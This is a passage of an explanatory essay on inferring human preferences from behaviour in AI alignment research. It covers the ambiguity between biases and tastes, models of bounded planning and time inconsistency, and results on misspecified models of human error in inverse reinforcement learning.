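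The actual program isn't given k or the agent's type in advance. It starts with equal probabilities over a range of tastes, beliefs, levels of impatience and amounts of noise, and updates them all together. Several explanations often remain plausible. For example, if there is a closed noodle shop along Beth's detour, she may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

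Evans and colleagues compared the program with people. In one experiment, 120 people who already had evidence that the agent liked the café rated explanations of the two routes, and they rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In another, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations, and they mentioned ignorance and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For each route, the program's three highest-scoring explanations, out of four, were the same as theirs.

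In the last experiment, the agent ate donuts on two occasions out of three. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, whereas a version that didn't allow for time inconsistency gave a higher probability to the donuts. Of 50 people, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. These figures are close, but the human figure had a margin of error of 7 points, so people may have been evenly divided. The program's figure also depends on its starting probabilities, and rises if large random errors are assumed to be less likely.

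These experiments test whether the program's conclusions match people's, and Evans and colleagues named finding another standard as a priority for later work. The program also treats Alice's preference without discounting as her real one. But her route would also fit the explanation that her tastes change as she gets near the donuts, much as account B says Daniel's change when he is tired.

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) has a different explanation for why people commit to eating healthily tomorrow but have a donut today. Following work in neuroscience, it assumes that one mental system suggests an action and that another can modify the suggestion, but only with effort. An assistant must then also work out whether the effort of resisting a donut is something the person really wants to avoid or an obstacle to what they want. Rohin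 Shah and colleagues have tried to learn people's biases from data instead of choosing a list in advance.

### People can plan only so far

People also fail because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan until a randomly chosen search budget runs out. The agent then carries out the most promising partial plan it has found and plans again from where it ends up.

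In one puzzle, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem. It should have collected two other keys first, and now it can never reach that gem. An observer who assumed perfect planning would conclude that the agent didn't want the blue gem. But if the agent plans only a few steps ahead, the mistake is good evidence that it wanted the blue gem.

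Eight people watched ten routes through such mazes and judged at regular intervals which gem the agent was trying to reach. The program's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann model. For example, when an agent turned back to fetch a key it had passed, the people's judgements and the program's estimates switched to another gem. The Boltzmann model's estimate did not, because that model treats undoing a step as a fairly likely mistake.

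Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested accuracy. Many of the routes came from their own model of planning, which made the test easier. A harder test used routes from five people, whose way of planning nobody had specified. Three quarters of the way through each route, the program's best guess was right 79% of the time in the gem mazes, against 33% for random guessing, and 73% of the time in a puzzle about spelling words with blocks, against 20%.

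These results depend on restricting the reward function as well as the planner. The program chose from lists of three to twenty sensible goals for a player. Failing was never one of them, although someone who wanted the blue gem to stay locked away might waste the key in the same way.

### Behaviour is not too far from the best

An observer who cannot say what kind of mistakes people make may still be willing to say how bad those mistakes can be. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume an upper limit on each observed person's regret and keep every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit.

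Suppose Daniel is tired one evening in five, and we assume he loses an average of no more than 0.2 per evening. His losses under each account are the ones we worked out earlier.

| Account | Average loss per evening | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| A: tiredness misleads him | 0.1 | Yes |
| B: he is fully rational | 0 | Yes |
| C: A with both parts negated | 0.4 | No |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | Yes |
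| Greedy planner, R_π | 0 | Yes |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | 1 | No |

The limit rules out the accounts in which Daniel mostly works against himself. His regrets under R and −R add up to a fixed total, as in the proof of the regret bound, so a limit below half of that total can't allow both. For example, his regrets under accounts A and C add up to 0.5. But if Daniel were tired every other evening, his regret would be 0.25 under each account, and no limit could rule out one without the other.

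A limit on regret rules nothing out until we fix the scale of the rewards, because dividing all of Daniel's scores by 1,000 would bring account C within the limit. Kim and colleagues therefore require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1. Even so, a reward function that gives every action the same score satisfies any limit. To avoid choosing that one, they pick the reward function under which the people they observe outperform a baseline, such as acting at random, by the most. This assumes that people do much better than the baseline, which is another normative assumption.

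The method is most useful for combining demonstrations from people who know different things. Kim and colleagues simulated a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts and 20 demonstrators who each knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of the maximum under the inferred reward. The shortfall averaged 0.389 with one demonstrator and was 0.043 with all 20. A method based on Boltzmann-like choice barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including needless detours.

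In a second test, each of five demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools. A small language model trained on all five ranked the best answer above a nearly correct one about 75% of the time. The Boltzmann-like method did so 32% of the time on average, which is worse than chance.

In both tests the researchers knew the true aim, but we can't calculate Daniel's regret until we know what he wants, so we can't check the limit just by watching him. When the limit is unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a generous one and tightening it while monitoring performance on separate data, though someone still has to decide what counts as good performance.

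### Some details do not matter

People are often confident that a behaviour is an error even when it has the same form as a taste. *Anchoring vs taste*, another of Armstrong's essays, describes someone who watches a film scene about a bar of chocolate and then says how much they would pay for the same bar.

| Scene | Detail | Price offered |
|---|---|---|
| A character spins a wheel to pick a price | The wheel gives £0.01 | £1 |
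| A character spins a wheel to pick a price | The wheel gives £100 | £3 |
| A character eats the bar | It has no nuts | £1 |
| A character eats the bar | It has nuts | £3 |

In both scenes, one detail changes the price from £1 to £3. Nearly everyone would call the effect of the wheel a bias and the effect of the nuts a taste, although a reward function could value chocolate more after a high number just as it could value chocolate more with nuts. *Three anchorings* adds an intermediate case, in which the seller is very rude. Armstrong predicts that people would pay less than they would to a polite seller, and that they would disagree about whether this was a mistake. Rudeness doesn't change the chocolate, but it may be a good reason to buy from someone else.

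The obvious solution is to restrict the reward function, for example by assuming that nobody's enjoyment of chocolate depends on a number they have just seen. But someone would then have to list every detail that doesn't affect enjoyment, and people would disagree about some of them, such as the seller's rudeness.

Armstrong proposes a more general rule. Suppose one part of a person's mind identifies the important features of a situation and sends them to another part, which estimates a price. Under Armstrong's rule, any feature the first part leaves out is irrelevant to the person's reward function. The first part sends "has nuts" but not the number on the wheel, so the number counts as irrelevant even though it affects the estimate.

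Armstrong then imagines a second agent with the same behaviour, in which the first part sends the number on the wheel and leaves out the nuts. By the same rule, this agent has a taste for high numbers and a bias towards nuts. Armstrong accepts that conclusion, but he wouldn't call the agent human. Both agents pay the same prices, so an observer would have to look inside their minds to apply the rule.

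### People recognise their own errors

An observer can also let people point out their own mistakes. Armstrong's example in *Normative assumptions* is regret, in the everyday sense. Someone is given a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. As behaviour alone, these statements may be sounds the person likes making for their own sake. If we assume that expressions of regret are accurate, we can infer that the person prefers the sword.

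Even then, two explanations remain. The person may be rational and honest, or they may want the sword, want to lie about it, and be so bad at getting what they want that they tell the truth.

Suppose the person can also influence which gift arrives, and tries to get the sword. Under the second account, the person must be good at getting gifts but hopeless at lying. This makes the account more complicated, so a preference for simplicity can now help us choose between the two, especially if many similar trials have the same result.

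The argument requires expressions of regret to be reliable, and often they aren't. People who open a present in front of the relative who chose it tend to say they love it, whether or not they do. If we list all the exceptions, the assumption becomes complicated too, and simplicity helps less. A reader of the essay imagined someone who regrets every choice; we could learn nothing from that person's regret. Armstrong also warns that using regret on its own could produce a system that merely minimises regret, and people can stop regretting things without getting what they want.

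He suggests asking people when regret, their own or someone else's, is likely to be genuine, and assuming their answers are correct. A habit would then count as an error if the person rejects it on reflection, as the smoker who wishes to quit does. Daniel may answer differently when rested than when tired, so the observer also has to assume which answers to believe.

### Armstrong's research agenda

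In 2019 Armstrong published a plan for turning one person's preferences into a single utility function. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the assumptions and the AI system does most of the inferring.

The plan starts from *partial preferences*, which are comparisons between two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. Armstrong chooses to define a person's preferences as the comparisons that occur in their mental models, and acknowledges that no fact about the world requires this definition. The theorem does not apply to this definition because mental models are not behaviour.

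A person makes very few such comparisons at any moment. The system would find others by working out how the person would answer short hypothetical questions, avoiding questions that might change their mind. It would weight each comparison by how strongly the person feels about it, extend the comparisons to new situations and add them up. People also have preferences about their preferences, and these would adjust the weights.

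Suppose that on a tired evening Daniel's wish to be fit counts for 3 in favour of exercise, and his wish to rest counts for 4 in favour of television. Television wins by 1, as in account B. If he would also prefer not to let tiredness run his life, and this preference halves the weight of his wish to rest, exercise wins by 1, as in account A. The plan gives an answer, but the answer depends on how the designers convert the strength of a feeling into a number.

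Armstrong gave the plan at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would be very useful elsewhere. One reader doubted that a machine could extend a wish for conscious beings to be happy, since nobody knows how to tell which physical systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this, but he thought the difficulty lay in an earlier step of the plan, which links the concepts in a person's head to things in the world.

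Charlie Steiner, who was sympathetic to the project, thought it had too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, large models with ample computing power had beaten systems built from human-designed features, and Steiner suspected that learning values might go the same way. Steiner also thought much of the difficulty was hidden in the step of finding out which mental model a person is using. Training a system to predict people wouldn't be enough, because better prediction pushes the system towards ever finer physical detail, while wants appear only in descriptions more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. Preferences about preferences worried Steiner too, because what people say about how to reason would often be disastrous if a machine acted on it.

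A commenter replied that machine learning already deals with generalising from examples, and that better algorithms would solve this problem too. Steiner answered that any set of examples can be generalised in many ways, and that people have to supply the information needed to pick the right one. Steiner agrees with Armstrong on this point. Even if a large model replaces the hand-designed parts, its designers still make normative assumptions, for instance when they choose the training examples.

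### Why people agree about one another

The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, yet people seem to understand one another fairly well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a study in which 18-month-old infants helped adults whose plans had failed. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum note in *Learning Structured Preferences* that both children and adults can infer other people's preferences from very little evidence.

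In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong proposes the assumption that people's models of one another are informative about their preferences and their rationality. People's judgments of others often match. Almost everyone agrees that a man who turns red, shouts and punches you is probably angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. Armstrong thinks this is because natural selection gave us all similar mental machinery for judging people, which we use on ourselves as well as on others. When Ruth works out what Daniel wants, she does roughly what he does when he thinks about himself, so they usually agree. The assumption resembles Lewis's principle of charity, with a biological reason for expecting the interpreter and the subject to be alike.

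Shared psychology can explain why people agree without showing that they are right. If everyone's psychology contained the same mistake, Ruth and Daniel would agree about him and both be wrong. Ruth's success at predicting him doesn't show that her account is right, because its double negation would predict him equally well. For the same reason, natural selection could not have favoured the right account for its predictions. It might have favoured people who were good at helping, since a neighbour who gets what they want is more likely to help in return. But that would make us good at judging what earns gratitude, which isn't always what serves a person best.

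Biology also doesn't explain the differences Miller found between American and Indian accounts of the same behaviour. Some of our assumptions presumably come from culture, as children hear adults call people greedy, tired or foolish and learn to use the words the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann write that people's shared assumptions are not learned from observations. That claim seems too strong if observations include what other people tell us. A child can learn from adults that anchoring is a mistake, provided the child already treats what adults say as a guide to what is true. The theorem requires only that the child start with some assumption of this kind.

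Researchers rely on the same shared judgement when they build models of people. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong points out that they often adjust a model until the agent looks human, for example by assuming near-rationality when there are few possible actions but not when there are many. He doesn't object to this, as long as researchers realise they are adding their own view of what is rational, and don't mistake it for the routine tuning that improves an image classifier.

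## What happens when the assumed model of human error is wrong, or is learned from data?

Researchers who adjust a model until the agent looks human will still get some things wrong, because nobody fully understands how people choose. A model is *misspecified* when the planner it assumes differs from the one a person has. This does little harm if small mistakes about the planner cause only small mistakes about the reward function, but a lot if they cause large ones. Researchers can also learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. Most tests of either approach have used simulated people, because the experimenters then know the true reward function.

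### How a wrong model misleads

Steinhardt and Evans's 2017 essay *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that people know everything relevant will conclude that this person wanted a walk. Similarly, if someone keeps forgetting and resetting their passwords, a program that doesn't model forgetting might infer from their keystrokes that they like resetting passwords.

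Their most detailed example simulates procrastination. A person has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers their utility by 1, and finishing it brings a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A fully rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all, but people often leave a task they care about until the last day.

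Hyperbolic discounting can explain this. Suppose R is 2.5 and arrives the day after the work, and the person divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. These numbers are invented, and the example omits the small penalty for delay.

| Plan | Cost as it seems today | Reward as it seems today | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work today | 1 | 2.5/2 = 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Work tomorrow | 1/2 = 0.5 | 2.5/3 = 0.83 | 0.33 |
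| Never work | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On each of the first eight days, working tomorrow looks best to the person. On the ninth, they can no longer put the work off, so they do it.

Steinhardt and Evans ran two inference programs on this kind of behaviour. The first assumed that the person was rational apart from random errors. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to the person than the effort. When the person finished on the last day, the program attributed the whole record to random error, and its estimate of R went back to roughly where it had started. The second program allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to the person not caring. An assistant that relied on the first program might have cancelled the task on day six.

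Choosing the model that predicts best may not prevent such mistakes. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work is right on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it could easily be right less often. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that knowing the real goal should help to predict details, such as how the person goes about the work. They reply that a similar expectation had failed in the language modelling of the time, where simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models based on grammar.

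Some of the problems in the essay come from having too little data about each person. When Rohin Shah republished it, he pointed out that a complete policy would remove those problems. But a program that assumes the wrong planner can misinterpret even a complete policy.

### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn how someone plans. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

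Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning a planner without making assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. The observer then has a record of what one planner does with many different reward functions, which was missing in Ruth's case. This assumption doesn't exclude the double negation, because a person could pursue the opposite of what they want in every task. Shah and colleagues therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's reward function in some tasks.

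They tested the idea on simulated agents that moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares in each grid carried a reward or a penalty, and a move sometimes sent the agent sideways. There were six kinds of agent:

- an optimal one
- a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter
- a myopic one, which planned only a few steps ahead
- an overconfident one, which treated the likeliest result of a move as likelier than it was
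- an underconfident one, which made the opposite mistake

Each kind also had a noisy version that chose by the Boltzmann formula, which made twelve agents in all.

The planner was a *value iteration network*. Value iteration, a standard way to find the best policy, gives every square a rough value, then repeatedly improves each value using those of the neighbouring squares. The network carried out ten rounds of a similar calculation but learned the details from data. Small changes to its inputs have smooth effects on its output, so an observer can also use it to infer the reward function, by holding the planner fixed and adjusting the rewards until the predicted moves match the observed ones.

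Shah and colleagues tried two algorithms. The first was given both the agent's reward function and its policy in 7,000 grids, and learned the planner from them. It then kept that planner fixed and inferred the rewards in 1,000 other grids. The second was given no rewards. It assumed that the agent was close to optimal by first training its planner network to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It used this network to make a first guess at the rewards behind 8,000 observed policies, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

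For comparison, Shah and colleagues also inferred rewards with networks trained to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent and then kept fixed. The score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by planning for the inferred reward function. The first two columns of figures below average the scores they report for each agent.

| How the observer modelled the agent | Six agents without noise | Six noisy agents | All twelve |
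|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, no rewards known | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network that assumed Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network that assumed optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Exact calculation that assumed optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than this gain. When they inferred the optimal agent's rewards with an exact calculation, they got 98.1% of the available reward. The algorithm that knew some rewards used a network instead and got 86.9%, even though the network's task was simplest for this agent.

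"Dwarfed" seems too strong for the whole set of agents. The 11-point loss comes from the optimal agent alone, and it is about as large as the average 10-point gain over assuming Boltzmann rationality. Shah and colleagues' conclusion does hold for agents without noise. For all six of these, five of them biased, an exact calculation that assumed optimality did better than either learning algorithm. Shah and colleagues suggest that rewards are easy to infer in these grids because an agent that eventually reaches the best square and stays there has shown the observer where it is. The same calculation did far worse with noisy agents, scoring below 9% for two of them.

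They also tried learning the planner and the rewards without starting from an optimal planner. The table shows the results for the optimal agent. The last column gives the share of the agent's moves that each version predicted correctly after the walls had moved.

| How planner and rewards were adjusted | Started from an optimal planner? | Share of reward | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn | Yes | 86.2% | 62.8% |
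| In turn | No | −4.2% | 63.0% |
| Together | Yes | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Together | No | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Without that starting point, the network predicted the agent's moves at least as well, but the rewards it inferred were useless as a guide to what the agent wanted. Their score was negative, which means that someone who acted on them would run into penalties. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect this result.

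### When biased behaviour reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that bias can make a person's reward function easier to infer, rather than harder, if the observer models the bias correctly.

One of their examples is a small grid with a hole in it and two prizes. The larger prize is worth 4, and the smaller one is worth either 0 or 1. A rational agent walks around the hole to the larger prize in both cases, so its route doesn't reveal the smaller prize's value. A myopic agent that looks only five steps ahead goes to the smaller prize only if it is worth 1. An observer who knows how far the agent looks ahead can therefore tell the two cases apart, much as Ruth's choices revealed more about her preferences when they were noisy than when they were perfectly rational.

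Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. They measured how uncertain the observer remained after watching the driver. This uncertainty is 1.386 when all four reward functions are equally likely, and 0.693 when two are equally likely and the other two are ruled out.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Uncertainty left | Similarity of estimated and true reward (1 = same direction) |
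|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward function was, so the observer learned almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead also merged there if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake the car in front if they cared a lot.

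Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality at various strengths in 20 small random environments. Given 30 steps of behaviour, the observer learned more from seven of the eight kinds, at one or more strengths, than from a rational agent. Many other strengths made inference worse, particularly the extreme ones, so the result doesn't show that bias usually helps.

The benefit also depends on having the right model. When the observer treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, the results were sometimes worse than making no inference. For example, a myopic agent may take a nearby prize because a larger one is too far away for it to consider. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality becomes falsely confident that the nearby prize is worth almost as much as the larger one, while someone who hadn't watched the agent would have remained undecided.

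An approximate model was often good enough to avoid this. In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. An observer who used the wrong formula for myopia did better too.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because they saw no way to check such inferences about real people. They could ask people what their rewards were, but would then have to decide how much biases had affected the answers. In a simulation, the experimenter decides in advance which part of the behaviour is bias. The results therefore measure how much an observer gains from knowing that Daniel undervalues exercise when he is tired, but they do not show whether he does.

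### Do small errors stay small?

Tests on a few simulated biases can't guarantee that an approximate model will be good enough in general. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for such a guarantee in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured a model's error by its *divergence*, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero when they are the same.

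Their first result is a discouraging one about actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed planner and any finite record of behaviour, there is a possible person whose choice probabilities are as close to the assumed ones as we like, but for whom the observer's squared error about the reward is more than half the largest possible.

The proof uses a hypothetical person who is unusually fond of actions within a very narrow range around each recorded action. The ranges are so narrow that this bias hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but every recorded action falls inside one. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist. They seem right, because the bias would have to match the record before anyone had made it.

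They also give a condition that rules out large errors. Suppose a single number θ describes the reward function, and we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ. The condition, called *strong log-concavity*, is that this curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount c. It has to hold for every action, under both the person's planner and the assumed one. If θ̃ is the value that the observer infers, then:

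average of (θ̃ − θ)² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. A more accurate model of the person reduces the divergence, and the limit on the average squared error falls in proportion.

Roughly, the condition requires that once an action starts to become less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues describe a simple grid that breaks this rule, where going up is the best move when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. Sensible behaviour can therefore fail the condition, and an observer who relies on the limit without checking could be badly wrong.

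Hong and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the divergence when the observer misjudges how far ahead a person looks, but it is too loose to be much use. With five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.97 mistaken for 0.98, the limit is about 667. Even a divergence of 5 would mean that the model typically gave the person's actions less than 1% of their real probability.

Their experiments are more informative. In simulated grids and a spacecraft-landing game, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the model of the person got worse. In one experiment, ten human players tried to land on a pad whose position varied, and a neural network learned to imitate them. Players tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the network's play. Its estimate steadily improved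 as the assumed planner changed from a nearly perfect pilot to the human imitation.

This was an easy problem, however, because the unknown reward was one number between 0 and 1, and the observer knew that everyone was trying to land on the pad. The experimenters could also check the answer because they had chosen the pad's position themselves.

### Which mistakes can an observer afford?

Without limits like these on what a person might want, guarantees are much harder to get. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer assume a planner f while the person uses a different planner g. They say that f tolerates g if every reward function the observer could infer ranks all policies in the same order as the person's true one. They proved that, for a planner like the Boltzmann one, this happens only when

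g(R) = f(t(R))

where t changes a reward function only in ways that leave the ranking alone, such as multiplying every score by the same positive number. In other words, the person has to behave exactly as the assumed planner would with an equivalent reward function.

A wrong value of β passes this test. An observer who thinks Ruth's β is 10 when it is 1 will infer scores that are all ten times too small, which doesn't change their ranking. Skalse and Abate proved that this is the only kind of mistake that passes the test when the observer uses the Boltzmann model. The model also requires Ruth to have the same β for every choice, from bicycles to pension funds.

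The Boltzmann model tolerates more kinds of error if the observer needs only the best policy, not the whole ranking. The person can then make any kind of error, as long as in every state they choose the best action most often and every other action at least sometimes. Under Account A, Daniel does not meet even this condition, because he usually takes the worse option when he is tired. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no mistakes, whether the observer needs the best policy or the whole ranking.

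A wrong discount factor fails both tests. Suppose a training course takes 90 units of effort now and leads to a promotion next year that Ruth values at 99. Her γ is 0.9, so the promotion is worth 89.1 to her today. The course would leave her 0.9 worse off, and with β = 1 she enrols 29% of the time. An observer who knows how much effort the course takes but thinks γ is 0.88 can explain that percentage only by inferring that she values the promotion at 101.25. With Ruth's real discount factor, a promotion that valuable would be worth 91.1 today, so enrolling is the better choice under the inferred reward function, although it is the worse choice under her true one.

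An assistant that keeps using 0.88 gives the right advice about this course but may give wrong advice about another. If another course takes 79 units of effort and leads to the same promotion after two years, Ruth would gain 1.2 by taking it, but the assistant would calculate a loss of 0.6.

A nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward function. Skalse and Abate, who had expected in 2022 that it would, proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1. If the assumed discount factor differs from the true one, however slightly, an observer can't be sure that the inferred reward function is within any distance smaller than 0.5 of the true one. If Ruth's observer had assumed 0.899 instead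 of 0.88, the same reversal would need stakes about 20 times as large, but the theorem puts no limit on the stakes. A similar theorem covers mistakes about where actions lead.

They also proved that tiny errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward, whether the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality or any other planner whose output changes smoothly with the reward. If Ruth's β is 1, she cycles on 50.25% of mornings when cycling is worth 0.01 more to her than the bus, and on 49.75% when it is worth 0.01 less. A slight miscount could lead the observer to mistake one case for the other, which counts as a complete reversal under their measure.

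This strictness is needed because an observer can't tell from a near-tie whether bad advice would hurt someone. She may be nearly indifferent and lose little, or she may have a strong preference and a very low β.

Hong and colleagues' more hopeful result is consistent with these theorems because it makes stronger assumptions. It assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, and it measures error by the numerical difference between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object to both. Doubling all of Ruth's scores greatly changes the numbers but not her preferences, and a very small reward function and its negative are numerically close but represent opposite preferences.

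Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the reward functions considered could remove some of their counterexamples. For example, if only one step in the environment carries a reward, the best policy doesn't depend on the discount factor, so misjudging the discount factor may do no harm. An observer can therefore make up for some ignorance of the planner by knowing more about what the person might want, as in the landing game, where everyone was known to be aiming for the pad.

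### Newer methods and real people

Shah and colleagues wrote that better neural-network planners would improve both of their algorithms. Their experiment was still the standard reference on the subject in 2024, when Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cited it as evidence that learning the planner involves serious practical difficulties. The later work described below doesn't repeat the comparison with a stronger planner or a language model, so it doesn't show whether the 2019 result still holds. A better planner would presumably recover some of the 11 points the network lost. It would not remove the need to know some rewards or to assume that people are nearly optimal, because the versions without either assumption already predicted the agents' moves well.

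The assumption that a person always plans in the same way also needs more testing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier research on learning people's errors treats a person's policy as fixed, although people improve with practice. Hong and colleagues did simulate partly trained pilots, and found that the error in the inferred reward still grew gradually with the error in the assumed human model.

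*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses ordinary machine-learning tools to recover rewards under a model equivalent to noisy choice. In simulations, it recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier neural-network method and stayed accurate as the number of actions grew. But if the person doesn't choose the way the model assumes, the method still returns a definite answer, which may not be what the person wants.

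Some evidence that models of error matter comes from machines working with people. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) cites a 2019 finding that agents trained without any account of human biases do poorly with human partners, especially in cooperative tasks. Researchers can measure how well such agents do without knowing what each player privately wants, as long as the task has an agreed score.

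Real people also differ from the simulated people used in most of these experiments. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recordings of simulated agents at work, and the researchers trained reward models on each person's ratings. Unlike simulated raters, the participants often gave different ratings to recordings that scored nearly the same under the task's official reward function. The researchers take this as a sign that people have preferences the official reward leaves out. But the ratings alone can't rule out that the participants shared the official aim and judged it inconsistently.

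## Do speech, brain data or source code remove the ambiguity?

An observer who can't tell whether a rating reflects someone's aims or a lapse of judgement could ask that person. People often talk about what they want, and neuroscientists can study the brains that produce both speech and behaviour. Speech and brain data each give far more information than a record of Ruth's journeys.

### Speech as more behaviour

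Armstrong agrees that speech is useful, but the theorem already covers it, because a policy specifies everything a person does, including what they say when asked what they want. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) points out that one of the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour is that they are always rational and speak only for effect, like a dishonest politician. He calls such statements "speech acts". An observer who interprets speech this way can predict what people will say but doesn't learn whether it is true. Adding everyone else's policy doesn't help, because the observer can interpret everyone's statements in the same way.

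Suppose Daniel spends a tired evening in front of the television and says the next morning that he wishes he had gone to the gym. Under account A, he is reporting a mistake. Under account B, he chose correctly and says this because his friends admire people who exercise.

An observer may need only a fairly weak assumption to take Daniel at his word. Suppose 100 people with his tastes all spend a tired evening watching television, and the next day 80 of them say it was a mistake and 20 say it wasn't. This could mean that it was a mistake and 80% of them told the truth, or that it wasn't and only 20% did. An observer who assumes that people tell the truth more than half the time must conclude that it was a mistake, even without knowing exactly how honest they are.

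Some indirect evidence also supports this assumption. People mostly tell the truth about things an observer can check, such as where they left the keys or whether it is raining. It is reasonable to expect similar honesty about wants, though this goes beyond the evidence, and people have unusual reasons to mislead others about what they want. The 50% rule would give the wrong answer if applied to people's thanks for unwelcome presents, and more thanks would only make the observer more confident in that answer. So the assumption is modest for Ruth's commute and much stronger for anything that involves politeness, pride or shame.

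Daniel may also be sincere but wrong, so the observer still has to choose between believing him when he is rested and believing him when he is tired.

Sammy Martin, a commenter on Armstrong's essay, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same beliefs and preferences lie behind both, any difference must come from bias. For example, people seem to discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated views, so some of their impatience is probably an error. Martin expected researchers would still have to label some biases by hand, but perhaps far fewer.

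Comparing people's actions with what they approve of could reduce the work, but a difference between the two shows only that at least one is biased. Daniel might approve of exercise because he is embarrassed about watching television, in which case the bias is in his approval. The comparison would not detect a bias that affects both equally.

### Three levels of access

Brain data might seem to escape the theorem, which concerns only behaviour. Armstrong distinguishes three levels at which an observer can know an agent.

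| Level | What the observer knows | What the observer knows about Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | What the agent does in response to any input | Everything he would do or say |
| White box | The algorithm that produces the behaviour | Every step by which his brain arrives at television |
| Structured white box | The algorithm, with its parts labelled as beliefs, preferences and so on | Which of those steps express what he wants |

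Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, so even with complete behavioural data we could not tell which one a person's brain runs. Armstrong thinks favouring simpler algorithms is a good way to choose between them, and a perfect brain scan would make that unnecessary by revealing the algorithm. But we would still not know from the algorithm alone what the person wants or how rational they are.

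Labelling the parts of an agent is harder. Suppose two parts both receive observations and both send signals to a third part, which selects actions. We could call the first part "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or the other way round, without changing any connection in the diagram. We could also treat both parts as connections that only carry signals and call everything else the action selector, which gives us the indifferent planner again.

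Daniel's case shows why this matters. Suppose neuroscientists find that his brain runs this line of Python, with `v` for his rested tastes and `d` for the effect of tiredness, as before:

`max(A,key=lambda a:v(a)-d(s,a))`

Accounts A and B share this calculation, and the line doesn't show whether `-d(s,a)` belongs to the planner or to the reward function. Finding `v` and `d` in separate brain regions wouldn't settle it either, because we would still have to decide whether the second region distorts Daniel's tastes or produces one of them.

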